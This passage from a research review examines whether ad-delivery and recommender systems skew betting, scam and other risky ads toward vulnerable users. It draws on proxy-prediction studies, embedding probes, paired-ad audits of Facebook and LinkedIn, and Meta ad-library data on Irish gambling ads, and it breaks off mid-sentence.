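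The study's evidence on proxies is more useful. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages that were only slightly informative, such as Britney Spears's. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. An engineer reading a list of such signals would have trouble guessing which traits they predicted.

Later studies checked their predictions against medical records. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) recruited emergency patients who agreed to share their records and Facebook history. They compared 114 patients who had a recorded diagnosis of depression and 569 who did not. Predictions based only on posts from before the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.69. This rose to 0.72 with posts from the six months before the diagnosis, and fell to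 0.62 when the posts stopped three months before it. Standard depression questionnaires match medical records about equally well.

Nearly all of the information was in the words of the posts. Posting times alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, and the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59. A ranker that logs taps and viewing times without analysing the text of posts would lack most of the information this model used, but it would have data on what people watched, which the study didn't examine.

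*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, tested how well posts predicted 21 groups of conditions in 999 patients. The AUC was 0.74 for diabetes, 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. Body-mass index predicted diabetes in the same patients with an AUC of 0.64. The markers for alcohol abuse included obvious words such as "drink", "drunk" and "bottle". Less obviously, religious language predicted diabetes even after the researchers controlled for age, sex and race, though they caution that this may be peculiar to their patients. Only 34 patients had a record of alcohol abuse and 64 of drug abuse, so the findings on addiction depend on few people.

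Age and gender may account for much of such a signal. In *Head versus heart*, predictions from Facebook language correlated at 0.31 with people's depression scores, but predictions from age and gender alone correlated at 0.25. A feed that shows more of something to depressed users may therefore be responding mainly to their age and gender.

Tufekci's hypothetical traveller, on the verge of a manic phase, is harder to detect, because a recommender would need a signal that changes as the episode approaches. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used Facebook activity to distinguish people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, people with mood disorders and healthy volunteers. The method worked more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalisation, and some differences between the groups grew as the hospitalisation came closer.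 Online behaviour therefore plausibly tracks a worsening illness, but telling patients from healthy volunteers is much easier than spotting the start of a manic phase in one person.

### Language models

Most of these studies counted words and topics, whereas newer ones use large language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a 2026 review, found 18 studies that tried to diagnose conditions from clinical, personal or social media text. Most reported that further training on examples of the task was crucial. In one, GPT-3.5 with such training detected depression and suicide risk in diaries better than GPT-4 without it. Both models are several generations old, so today's systems may well do better.

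The data in these studies may also be easier to make predictions from than the data a platform holds. Ling and Chorney (2026), in *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, think current accuracy estimates are probably too high because the studies rely on commercial models. Their own test uses interview transcripts, in which people discuss their state of mind at length, and few feed users leave anything similar in their logs.

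*Transforming social media text into predictive tools for depression through AI* describes a system that estimates a user's answer to each item of the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, from the user's ordinary posts most relevant to that item. A company that ran such a system on its users would be looking for depression on purpose, so any targeting that followed would not be emergent.

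### Betting records

Gambling researchers can use operators' records. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* summarises two studies of voluntary self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask an operator to block them. Finkenwirth and colleagues compared 2,157 Canadian online gamblers who had self-excluded with 17,526 who hadn't. The best predictor was variation in the amount bet per session. Haeusler studied the payments of 2,696 customers of the bookmaker bwin and found that the frequency and size of deposits helped to predict self-exclusion, as did reversed withdrawals, in which a player requests a payout and then cancels the request.

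Warning signs of problem gambling can appear early. *Online Problem Gambling* describes how Braverman and Shaffer grouped 530 bwin sports bettors by how they bet in their first month. Of those in the high-risk group, 70% later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) looked for the causes of self-exclusion in data from three platforms operating in six countries.

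Self-exclusion is an imperfect sign of a gambling problem. Many people with a problem never ask to be blocked, and someone who closes an account may have moved to another bookmaker. Some researchers use questionnaires instead. The review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* lists a French study that compared an operator's records with players' scores on a standard problem-gambling scale.

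Social media platforms lack a bookmaker's records, but they receive an important part of them when a betting company reports every deposit to the ad system. They receive much less if the company reports only first deposits.

Platforms also have data on compulsive use of their own products. In *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences*, Facebook activity moderately predicted people's scores on a scale of social network use disorder.

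### Why a weak guess is enough for ranking

An AUC of 0.72 makes for a poor test when a condition is rare. As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 users have a gambling disorder. A classifier flags 65% of them and also flags 33% of everyone else, which is typical of an AUC of about 0.72. The share of flagged users who have the disorder is:

650 / (650 + 32,670) ≈ 2%

If 1% of users have the disorder, 98% of the people the classifier flags are false positives. If one user in six had it, roughly the share of patients with depression in Eichstaedt and colleagues' sample, about 28% of the people flagged by the same classifier would have the disorder. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*, Eichstaedt points out that an algorithm that called nobody depressed would have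 been 85% accurate. For a condition that affects 1% of people, it would be 99% accurate.

A ranker only orders users by score, so it doesn't need to classify anyone as having the disorder. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users have the disorder, and a betting ad goes to the highest-scoring users, who include 20% of those with the disorder and 5% of everyone else. A classifier with an AUC of about 0.72 can achieve this. The ad reaches 200 people with the disorder and 4,950 without it. People with the disorder are four times as likely as others to see the ad, even though 96% of the audience don't have it.

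This selection can also be profitable. Suppose people with the disorder make a deposit after one ad in 50, and everyone else after one ad in 1,000. The platform gets 119 deposits per 100,000 ads if it shows the ad at random and 174, or 46% more, if it shows the ad to the top scorers. In this example, 96% of the top scorers don't have the disorder. A doctor would reject a test with that many false positives, but an ad system wastes only one ad on each.

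The example assumes the score predicts the disorder. A real system would rank people by predicted deposits, so people with the disorder would rank high only to the extent that their behaviour predicted depositing. Even if they did rank high, the company might not notice, because nearly everyone in the audience would still not have the disorder.

### Unnamed traits in an embedding

Ordinary recommenders train on engagement rather than diagnoses, so information about health would have to enter their embeddings indirectly. A very simple recommender might store two numbers for each user (u₁ and u₂) and two for each video (v₁ and v₂), and predict interest as follows:

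predicted interest = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Suppose the same users tend to watch late-night poker streams, clips of slot-machine wins and videos about quick loans. The model has only two numbers per user, so it may reduce its errors most by using u₁ for all three. A high u₁ then predicts interest in the whole group of videos. It may also be common among people with a gambling problem, although nobody labelled that problem in the training data. In a real system, such a pattern is usually spread over many numbers, so reading them one by one would not reveal it.

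Researchers test for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the embeddings of users whose trait they know. The simplest kind gives each number in the embedding a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b

If this score separates new users with the trait from new users without it, the embedding contains information about the trait. Kosinski and colleagues similarly compressed each person's likes into 100 numbers, or 30 when predicting drug use, and fitted a simple regression to them.

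*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that a recommender may encode gender even if its data never mention it. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured this in three types of recommender in *RAID*, a study on removing such information. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on 80% of users and tested it on the rest. The table gives the probe's balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each group averaged over the groups.

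| Data | Users | Gender (chance: 50%) | Age in three groups (chance: 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (film ratings) | 6,040 | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | 130,046 | 71–73% | 54–58% |
| LFM-2B (music) | 19,972 | 62–68% | 33–34% |

The probe recovered gender from all three datasets but did no better than chance on age in one of them. On data from the video platform Kuaishou, it scored only 15% to 24% for an anonymised user feature with seven possible values, where chance is 14%. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports similar results, with up to 76% for gender and 61% for age. Probes therefore recover even basic traits only partly, and their success depends on the data.

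Someone without access to a recommender's embeddings can still infer users' traits from its recommendations. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) used the films recommended to MovieLens users to infer their gender with up to 76% accuracy and their occupation, from 21 categories, with up to 21% accuracy. A classifier can raise plain accuracy figures like these by favouring the most common group.

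Nobody appears to have published a similar probe of a recommender for depression, gambling disorder or any other health condition. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) comes fairly close. It splits user embeddings into readable patterns of behaviour and tests whether these can identify people who said in a survey that they had become parents or moved house in 2021. It left out other life events, such as divorce or a new job, because too few people reported them or because they weren't associated with changes in what people bought. Some vulnerabilities may be just as hard to detect in shopping records.

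Wearable devices provide better evidence. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 15 million weeks of Apple Watch and iPhone data from 162,000 people, including steps, heart rate, walking speed and wrist temperature. Without any health labels, the model learned to give similar embeddings to different weeks from the same person. Simple probes then detected pregnancy with an AUC of 0.86, diabetes with 0.77 and respiratory infection with 0.75.

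Simple averages of the same measurements, combined with age, sex and body-mass index, did nearly as well in some cases, scoring 0.80 for pregnancy and 0.74 for diabetes. *OpenMHC* (2026) rebuilt Apple's model and compared it and several others with a similar baseline. None of the models beat the baseline on medical conditions, though only the baseline received the demographic data. The Apple study shows that an embedding can contain health information without anyone asking for it. But heart rate and walking speed are much more directly related to health than a viewing history is, so a recommender's embeddings may contain considerably less of it.

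A probe can succeed even if the information it finds has little effect on which posts the ranker puts first. A probe for gambling disorder could also succeed just by picking out young men, if they have the disorder more often than others.

### Sensitive interest labels

Some platforms have offered advertisers named categories of sensitive interests. Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues (2019), in *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?*, found that Facebook had labelled 67% of its users across 197 countries with interests linked to potentially sensitive data, which include health, politics and sexual preference. According to Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025), Meta's AI assigns such interests automatically, and users never directly disclosed much of the information in their profiles.

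A label is a guess about what interests a user, so a nurse and a patient might both be labelled as interested in diabetes. This does not settle whether the law treats the guess as health data.

An advertiser who picks a targeting label has specified whom to reach. The Markup's *Facebook Says It's Dropped "Sensitive" Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) reports that Meta removed this option for health conditions and other sensitive topics in January 2022. X still allowed similar targeting in 2025. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) used X's ad archive to show that major brands were targeting people by health conditions, and that Dell had targeted people interested in specific medications.

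After a platform removes a label from advertisers' targeting options, its delivery model can still learn from the behaviour behind that label, because the behaviour remains in the data.

### A live ad system given a health signal

*Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system* (Yom-Tov, 2018) tested whether a commercial ad system can learn to find people who may be ill. Google ads shown to people who searched for symptoms or diagnosis of lung, breast or colon cancer led to a medical questionnaire. When someone completed it, agreed to take part and had a score that suggested cancer, the website reported a conversion to Google, as a shop would report a sale, but Google's system didn't receive the answers.

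Over four weeks, 70,586 people saw the ads and 6,484 clicked. The share of clickers who counted as conversions rose from almost nothing to an average of 11% in the last ten days, while the number of people who saw the ads each day stayed roughly constant. Yom-Tov concludes that the system learned to find people with suspected cancer.

This is plausible, but there was no parallel campaign without the health signal for comparison. A conversion also required a completed questionnaire, which only 1,049 people submitted, so the system may partly have learned who finishes questionnaires. The breast cancer results give some reason to suspect this. In an earlier part of the study with 308 Bing users, past searches predicted high scores for colon cancer with an AUC of 0.74, but for breast cancer with an AUC of only 0.50, no better than chance. Yet the Google campaign reached 11% for breast cancer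 and 9% for colon cancer. Alternatively, Google may have had better signals than the Bing searches provided.

Yom-Tov chose the health outcome, so this was not emergent targeting. A betting company that reports deposits gives an ad system the same kind of signal without choosing a health outcome. The prediction studies make it likely that the system's data contain information about who gambles compulsively. They can't show whether a deployed system uses that information to decide who sees betting ads, because none of them recorded what each user was shown.

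## Paired-ad experiments: what delivery systems do when the advertiser is neutral

Anyone can buy an ad, so researchers can test a delivery system from outside the platform. They choose who is eligible to see an ad, then read the platform's report on who saw it. They can learn little from a single ad, though. If 60% of its viewers are men, more men may have been online that day, other advertisers may have outbid the researchers for women, or the system may have predicted that men would click more often.

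Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, dealt with this problem on Facebook by running ads in pairs or larger sets. A paired-ad audit has five steps:

1. The researchers choose an audience without favouring any group, such as all adults in the United States or an uploaded list with equal numbers of Black and white people.
2. They create two ads that differ in one respect, such as the picture or the employer.
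3. They run both ads at the same time with the same audience, budget, bidding method and objective.
4. They collect the platform's counts of people reached, broken down by gender, age or region.
5. They compare the make-up of the two groups of viewers.

The advertiser's choices, the people online and the competing advertisers are the same for both ads, so any difference between the two groups of viewers must come from how the platform handles the ads. If both ads reach 60% men, the audit has found no difference in delivery, even though both audiences are mostly men.

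To check that a difference isn't just chance, researchers calculate a z-score:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of, say, women among each ad's viewers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and s is the share of women among the two ads' viewers combined. If the system treated the ads alike, a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about one time in twenty.

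Facebook reports viewers' gender and region but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which usually include race. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Anyone from the list who saw the ad in Raleigh was then almost certainly white. They reversed the regions in a second list to distinguish racial differences from regional ones. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen areas, so the researchers couldn't infer those viewers' race.

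### The same audience, but different viewers

Ali and colleagues started with an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics. When the ads contained only a link and a blank picture, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers and 40% of the cosmetics ad's viewers. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but after the researchers added a picture, the bodybuilding ad's viewers were on average more than 75% men and the cosmetics ad's viewers more than 90% women.

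In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures about six and a half hours into the run. Within an hour, the gender balance of the two audiences had reversed. Men's and women's click rates hadn't changed significantly, so viewers' reactions probably didn't cause the reversal. The researchers suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures automatically.

The researchers tested this by making ten pictures 98% transparent, five likely to interest men and five likely to interest women. Users saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. The transparent pictures produced about the same skew as the visible ones. When the ads targeted random phone numbers, the people reached were about 43% men for the "male" pictures and 39% for the "female" ones. When all American adults were eligible, the figures were 58% and 44%. The researchers had expected a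 larger gap with the larger audience, because it gives the system more people to choose from.

These results affect the earlier betting example, in which a platform had to show some betting ads as a test before it could learn who clicked on them. A system that recognises pictures can skip part of that test, because it could send a new ad with a roulette wheel straight to people who had responded to similar ads.

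Ali and colleagues then ran more realistic ads. They advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. They also advertised music lists and several kinds of housing. Every ad in a set had the same target audience and bidding method.

| Ad | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Best country albums | 80% white |
| Best albums of all kinds | 45% white |
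| Best hip-hop albums | 13% white |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi jobs | 75% Black |
| Luxury homes to rent | 27% white |
| Cheap houses to buy | 49% white |

The housing results show why a comparison ad is necessary. The researchers also ran a plain ad that linked to Google. Its audience had roughly the same share of Black users as the luxury rental ad's, although the uploaded list was half white. The ad for cheap houses reached many more white people than the plain ad did, which suggests that it was the unusual one. Without the plain ad, someone looking at the rental ad's audience might have concluded that Facebook was steering luxury rentals towards Black users.

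Ali and colleagues caution that other ads for lumber jobs may not reach the same kind of audience. Their job and housing figures also predate Meta's Variance Reduction System. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta now uses this system to even out delivery of housing, job and credit ads.

### When one group costs more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an ad for careers in science and engineering that was explicitly meant to be gender neutral. Fewer women than men saw the ad, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click. It reached fewer women because each view by a woman cost more. Many advertisers compete for young women, especially those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary from the Lazaridis Institute.

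The price of a view can outweigh a user's interest in the ad. Suppose a view costs one cent for a man and two cents for a woman, and men click on 2% of views and women on 3%. A dollar buys 100 views and two clicks from men, or 50 views and 1.5 clicks from women. A system that maximizes clicks per dollar will show the ad to men.

Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that low-budget campaigns lose the auctions to show ads to women. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience for ads with very low budgets and less than 45% for ads with high budgets, which is consistent with that explanation.

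A skew therefore doesn't always reflect something the system has learned about people's tastes. In the science-careers case, inferring tastes from the skew would get the direction wrong. The same error is possible with vulnerable people. If shops bid little for people deep in debt because those people seldom buy anything, a betting ad could reach them cheaply. They would then see more betting ads than others even if the system predicted that they were no more likely to bet. Removing signs of debt from the model that scores betting ads would not fix this, because the difference comes from the shops' bids.

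Running ads in pairs removes most, but perhaps not all, of this problem, since both ads face the same prices. According to Facebook's documentation, as quoted by Ali and colleagues, an ad with a higher relevance score costs less to deliver. If one ad in a pair is more relevant to everybody, its budget will buy more impressions, and it may reach more of the expensive users, much as a bigger budget did. This can't explain why the cosmetics ad reached so many women, since women were the expensive group and the bodybuilding ad had the same budget. But it could matter when the gap between paired ads is only a few percentage points.

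### Jobs that need the same skills

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) used pairs of ads for similar jobs at two employers whose workforces differed in gender makeup. Because the jobs were similar, a platform could not defend a skew in delivery by saying that it shows each job to the people best qualified for it.

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
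|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (in car dealerships, 17.9% are women) | Reeds Jewelers (in jewellery stores, 62% are women) |

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with different but equivalent audiences and an objective that favoured people likely to respond. On Facebook, all nine runs skewed significantly in the same direction as the existing workforces. For example, the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, eight of nine runs had no significant skew. The ninth had a skew just above the significance threshold, in a direction the researchers hadn't expected.

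The LinkedIn result is weaker than it looks because the runs were small and LinkedIn doesn't report gender. The researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, as Ali and colleagues had inferred race, but LinkedIn hides a county when two or fewer people there saw the ad. In one run of the driver ads, among views where gender could be inferred, women accounted for 233 of 474 for the Domino's ad (49.2%) and 232 of 426 for the Instacart ad (54.5%). The gap is just over five points in the expected direction, but the formula gives a z-score of about 1.6, and a gap this size would need more views to be significant. LinkedIn's system may be fairer than Facebook's, but these runs could easily have missed a moderate skew.

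Imana and colleagues also repeated the Facebook ads with the "reach" objective, under which the platform tries to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank for all three kinds of job, but most runs still had a significant skew. Asking for responses therefore probably increases the skew, but Facebook's system produced some even when the advertiser asked only for a large audience.

These pairs rule out qualifications as an explanation, but not interest. Women may be more inclined to drive for Instacart, perhaps because they know other women who do, in which case the system would be matching ads to interests.

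### Colleges with a poor record

Most of these audits examine people who miss an opportunity because they never see the ad. Ads for gambling or scams would instead harm people who do see them. College ads could do either. In the United States, studies have found that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere, and critics have accused such colleges of targeting Black students.

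Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired Meta ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for three public ones. All six had online programmes and fairly open admissions. At the for-profit Strayer University, 79% of students are Black, compared with 7% at Colorado State University, the public college it was paired with. The ads used the same headline apart from the college's name, with a picture of the campus or a logo. They went to audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters.

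In all six runs, Black users made up a larger share of the for-profit college ad's viewers than of the public college ad's, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own ads. They chose Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones, since each type of college featured those faces more often. The gap grew, for example from 7 to 11 percentage points for Strayer and Colorado State in the runs they compare.

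They also advertised three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny: DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser. Black users again made up a larger share of the audience for all three ads than for the public colleges' ads, and the gap was significant for two. In one DeVry run, 52% of viewers were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

Imana and colleagues attribute the skew to Meta's algorithms, since both ads in a pair had the same audience and faced the same competition. That seems right, but the algorithms could have produced the skew without predicting that Black users would be more interested. The gaps are small enough that a difference in how far each ad's budget went could explain part of them, if Black users cost less to reach. The 2019 budget test changed the share of men by about ten points, though nobody measured its effect on the audience's racial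 makeup.

The college audit comes closest to testing a harmful product. It measured the race of the people who saw the ads, but not whether they were desperate for work, already in debt or easily misled by recruiters. None of the audits described here advertised gambling, diets or high-interest loans, and none divided its audience by health.

### Changing only the face in the picture

*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) tested Facebook ads for a career guide that differed only in the person pictured. The ads used 100 stock photos of people of different ages, genders and races. Ads showing Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads showing white people.

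Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, so the team repeated the experiment with computer-generated faces. They changed the apparent age, race or gender of the same "person" while keeping the rest of the picture as constant as they could. The audience for ads showing adult Black faces was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for ads showing adult white faces. The skew was smaller in job ads with generated faces, but still significant.

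Besides matching viewers to people who looked like them, Facebook's system showed pictures of children more to women, and pictures of teenage girls and young women disproportionately to men, particularly men aged 55 and over. The researchers hadn't asked for that audience, and an advertiser promoting a career guide has no obvious reason to want it. The most likely explanation is that older men had responded to similar pictures in the past, but the experiment recorded who saw the ads and can't show why the system chose those viewers.

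### Nearly 200,000 tests on Meta

The outside audits involve at most a few hundred ads each, and the researchers could measure only a few traits. Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to examine 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more versions of a campaign on randomly separated groups of users. They checked whether the people who saw each version differed in age, gender, other recorded characteristics, and the 72 numbers that make up Meta's user embedding.

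They measured each difference in standard deviations and counted those above 0.2. For gender, when about half the viewers are men, 0.2 is a gap of roughly ten percentage points. As a check, they ran the same comparison on 3,204 "lift tests", which randomly withhold a campaign from some users and so should have no such gaps.

| Tests | Share of differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Lift tests | 0.16% |
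| All A/B tests | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, optimised for conversions such as sales | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, optimised for awareness | 5.07% |

The 22% figure overstates what the delivery system does by itself, because many advertisers gave the two versions different audiences or budgets. The last two rows come from 46,912 tests in which the versions had the same audience, budget, bidding and goal. The gaps are larger when advertisers want conversions, which agrees with the smaller audit of job ads. Predicting who will buy something depends more on differences between people than showing an ad widely does.

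Burtch and colleagues nearly eliminated the gaps by further restricting the tests to awareness campaigns with a single still image per version and about one view per person. Few real campaigns meet these conditions, and only three tests in the main sample did. None of the differences in those three exceeded 0.2. In 17 more qualifying tests from the previous two years, about 3% of the differences in the embedding exceeded 0.2.

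The embedding results show that different ads reach people who differ in age, gender and the behavioural summary that Meta uses to rank ads. The outside audits couldn't measure that last difference. The study includes no explanation of what any of the 72 numbers represents, and it doesn't separate betting ads from shoe ads.

It also suggests how an advertiser could reach a vulnerable audience by accident. A/B tests measure the effects of an ad's content and its audience together. A betting company that tries two pictures and keeps the one that brings in more deposits may credit the picture itself, when it brought in more because Meta's system showed it to heavier gamblers.

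### From race and gender to vulnerability

Paired-ad experiments are good evidence that a delivery system can treat people differently based on traits the advertiser didn't mention. The results on race are especially useful because Facebook's users don't state their race in their profiles. A racial skew must therefore come from other information, such as the pages people liked, where they live or how they responded to earlier ads. A system that targeted people with a gambling disorder would also have to rely on proxies.

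Extending the findings on race to gambling disorder is still an inference. Race and gender divide users into large groups whose buying habits differ in many well-known ways, and the system has huge numbers of examples of each. People with a gambling disorder are a small minority. The studies of betting records make it plausible that a system could tell them apart from other gamblers, but none of the paired-ad experiments described here tested whether one does.

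Researchers could also mistake a skew by gender for a response to vulnerability, just as a probe for gambling disorder might only be picking out young men. To find out whether a delivery system responds to the disorder itself, they would have to compare how it delivers ads to young men with and without the disorder.

Researchers could, in principle, adapt the method that Ali and colleagues used for race. They would recruit people with a gambling disorder in one region and similar people without it in another, upload both groups as a single audience, and run a betting ad alongside an ad for something ordinary. They would then repeat the test with the regions reversed. If the betting ad reached relatively more people with the disorder both times, the system would be responding to something connected with the disorder.

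North Carolina's public voter records include race, but lists of people with gambling disorders are private, so participants would have to let researchers upload their details to an advertising company. The experiment would also show betting ads to people trying to stop gambling. Researchers could much more safely advertise debt advice instead, but the result might not hold for betting ads.

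## Who was shown ads for gambling, scams and other risky products

Researchers who want to know who sees real ads for betting, loans and scams have to study ads that companies placed. Unlike the researchers in paired-ad experiments, those companies often choose their viewers. An advertiser on Facebook can set an age range, upload a customer list, or ask for a lookalike audience of users whom Facebook judges similar to the people on such a list.

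Any of these choices can produce a skew that looks like emergent targeting. If most of a bookmaker's customers are men, an ad for its customer list will reach mostly men, even if the bookmaker leaves the gender setting at "all". Users' own habits can also produce a skew, since people who already bet will probably get more betting ads than people who don't. The available studies differ in how many of these explanations they can rule out.

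### Scams and clickbait in 132 people's feeds

In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues paid American Facebook users to install a browser extension that saved the ads in their desktop news feeds for three months. Several members of the team had also worked on the 2019 paired-ad experiments. Of the 184 people they recruited, 132 contributed at least 30 ads each. The extension also recorded how each advertiser had chosen its audience, which Facebook discloses to users who ask why they are seeing an ad.

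The researchers and two trained students sorted 32,587 of the ads by hand. To judge whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the advertised website and looked up reviews of the company. In monthly surveys, participants disliked about half of the deceptive ads, the clickbait and the ads that seemed to break Facebook's rules. They disliked 44% of ads on subjects that Facebook treats as sensitive, such as loans, weight loss and gambling, compared with 29% of ordinary ads. Ali and colleagues call the first four categories "problematic".

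Problematic ads made up about 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but some people saw far more of them than others. Thirty-six participants accounted for 80% of all views of deceptive ads, compared with 60 participants for ordinary ads.

The researchers then estimated how the mix of ads varied with a participant's age, gender, race and education. The table compares participants born before 1980 with younger ones. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the share of a person's ads.

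| Type of ad | All ads | Only ads open to every US adult |
|---|---|---|
| All problematic ads | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Deceptive ads | +1.1 | +1.1 (not significant) |

The figures for all ads reflect both the advertisers' choices and Facebook's. Advertisers probably caused part of the difference, because those who ran deceptive ads and clickbait included older people in their audiences more often than ordinary advertisers did.

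The last column excludes advertisers' targeting by covering only ads left on Facebook's default setting. These ads had no age limit, customer list or chosen interests, so all 267 million adult users in the United States were eligible to see them. About 22% of the problematic ads were of this kind. Even among these ads, clickbait made up a larger share of what older people saw.

The evidence on scams is weaker. Only 1.8% of the ads in the sample were deceptive, and the extra 1.1 points for older people among untargeted ads could have been due to chance. Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait overall, which the researchers attribute to advertisers' targeting because the difference wasn't significant among untargeted ads. But the estimate for untargeted ads was still 1.1 points, so the smaller sample may explain why it wasn't significant. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive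 ads among the untargeted ones, but the panel had only 16 Hispanic members.

Even for clickbait, the study does not establish why Facebook's system favoured older viewers. They may have clicked on similar ads before, in which case the system was matching ads to interests. They may also have cost less to reach, which would make it easier for advertisers with low bids to reach them. The researchers had no data on budgets.

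Ali and colleagues cite research suggesting that older people may be more susceptible to such content, but age is not a vulnerability in itself. They didn't examine whether people with gambling addictions saw more gambling ads.

Women saw 4.5 points fewer financial ads than men did, and the gap was about the same for untargeted ads. It is hard to call the gap either protection or exclusion, because the category includes both savings accounts and high-interest loans.

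Most advertisers left Facebook much of the choice of who saw their ads, and 73% of the ads used no interest targeting. As many as a quarter of the ads on non-financial sensitive subjects, such as weight loss and gambling, used lookalike audiences, where the advertiser and Facebook share that choice. Suppose a betting company uploads a list of its 1,000 biggest depositors, 300 of whom have a gambling problem, and asks for more people like them. Facebook's system looks for traits the people on the list have in common. If some of those traits are typical of problem gamblers, the new audience will contain an unusually high number of them, even though the company asked only for people like its biggest depositors.

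### Gambling ads in Ireland

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the ads they show, along with figures on who saw them. For *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women*, Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Meta's public ad library to study 88 betting operators with Irish licences. They collected up to 20 recent ads from each operator in January and February 2025, before Ireland began phasing in a law that will require users to opt in to gambling ads. All 411 ads in the study came from the 24 operators that had any in the library.

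Summed across all the ads, reach was 12.69 million for men and 5.46 million for women, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Someone who saw ten of the ads counts ten times, which is why the total reach of 18.4 million accounts is larger than the country's population of about 5 million.

Explicit targeting explains only a little of the gap between men and women. The operators aimed 91 ads at men only and none at women only. The other 320 ads were open to all genders or had no stated target, and they reached 10.96 million men. If the men-only ads reached no women, those 320 ads account for all 5.46 million women reached, and their ratio of men to women was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for all the ads.

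The ratio should also be adjusted for the proportions of men and women among Facebook and Instagram users in Ireland, but the paper has no figures on this. The user base alone would produce a ratio of 2.0 only if men made up two thirds of the available audience, which seems unlikely. If they made up 55%, the ads would still have reached men about 1.6 times as often as women, relative to their numbers.

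Customer lists are a more serious alternative explanation for the skew. An ad open to "all" genders may have gone to a list of the operator's existing customers, most of them men. Petrovskaya and colleagues recorded each ad's age and gender settings but couldn't tell whether the people it reached were already customers. Ordinary interest could also produce the skew, since young men in Ireland are more likely than others to bet.

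The gap was widest among the youngest adults:

| Age | Men reached | Women reached | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 1.39 million | 0.44 million | 3.1 |
| 25–34 | 4.52 million | 1.66 million | 2.7 |
| 35–44 | 3.16 million | 1.49 million | 2.1 |
| 45–54 | 2.02 million | 1.01 million | 2.0 |
| 55–64 | 1.02 million | 0.53 million | 1.9 |
| 65 and over | 0.57 million | 0.33 million | 1.7 |

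The figure of 2.3 compares men of all ages with women of all ages, although a press release from the University of Cambridge, where the lead author works, applies it to young men. The gap between men and women aged 25 to 34 is larger. The paper doesn't break down the reach of men-only ads by age, so those ads may account for some of the difference between age groups.

Being a young man is a risk marker for problem gambling, but it isn't a disorder. According to an Irish survey that Petrovskaya and colleagues cite, 1.3% of men aged 25 to 34 are high-risk gamblers, compared with 0.2% of women of the same age. Nearly 99% of the men in that age group are therefore not high-risk gamblers. If the ads reached people of each gender without regard to how they gamble, the share of high-risk gamblers among viewers aged 25 to 34 would be:

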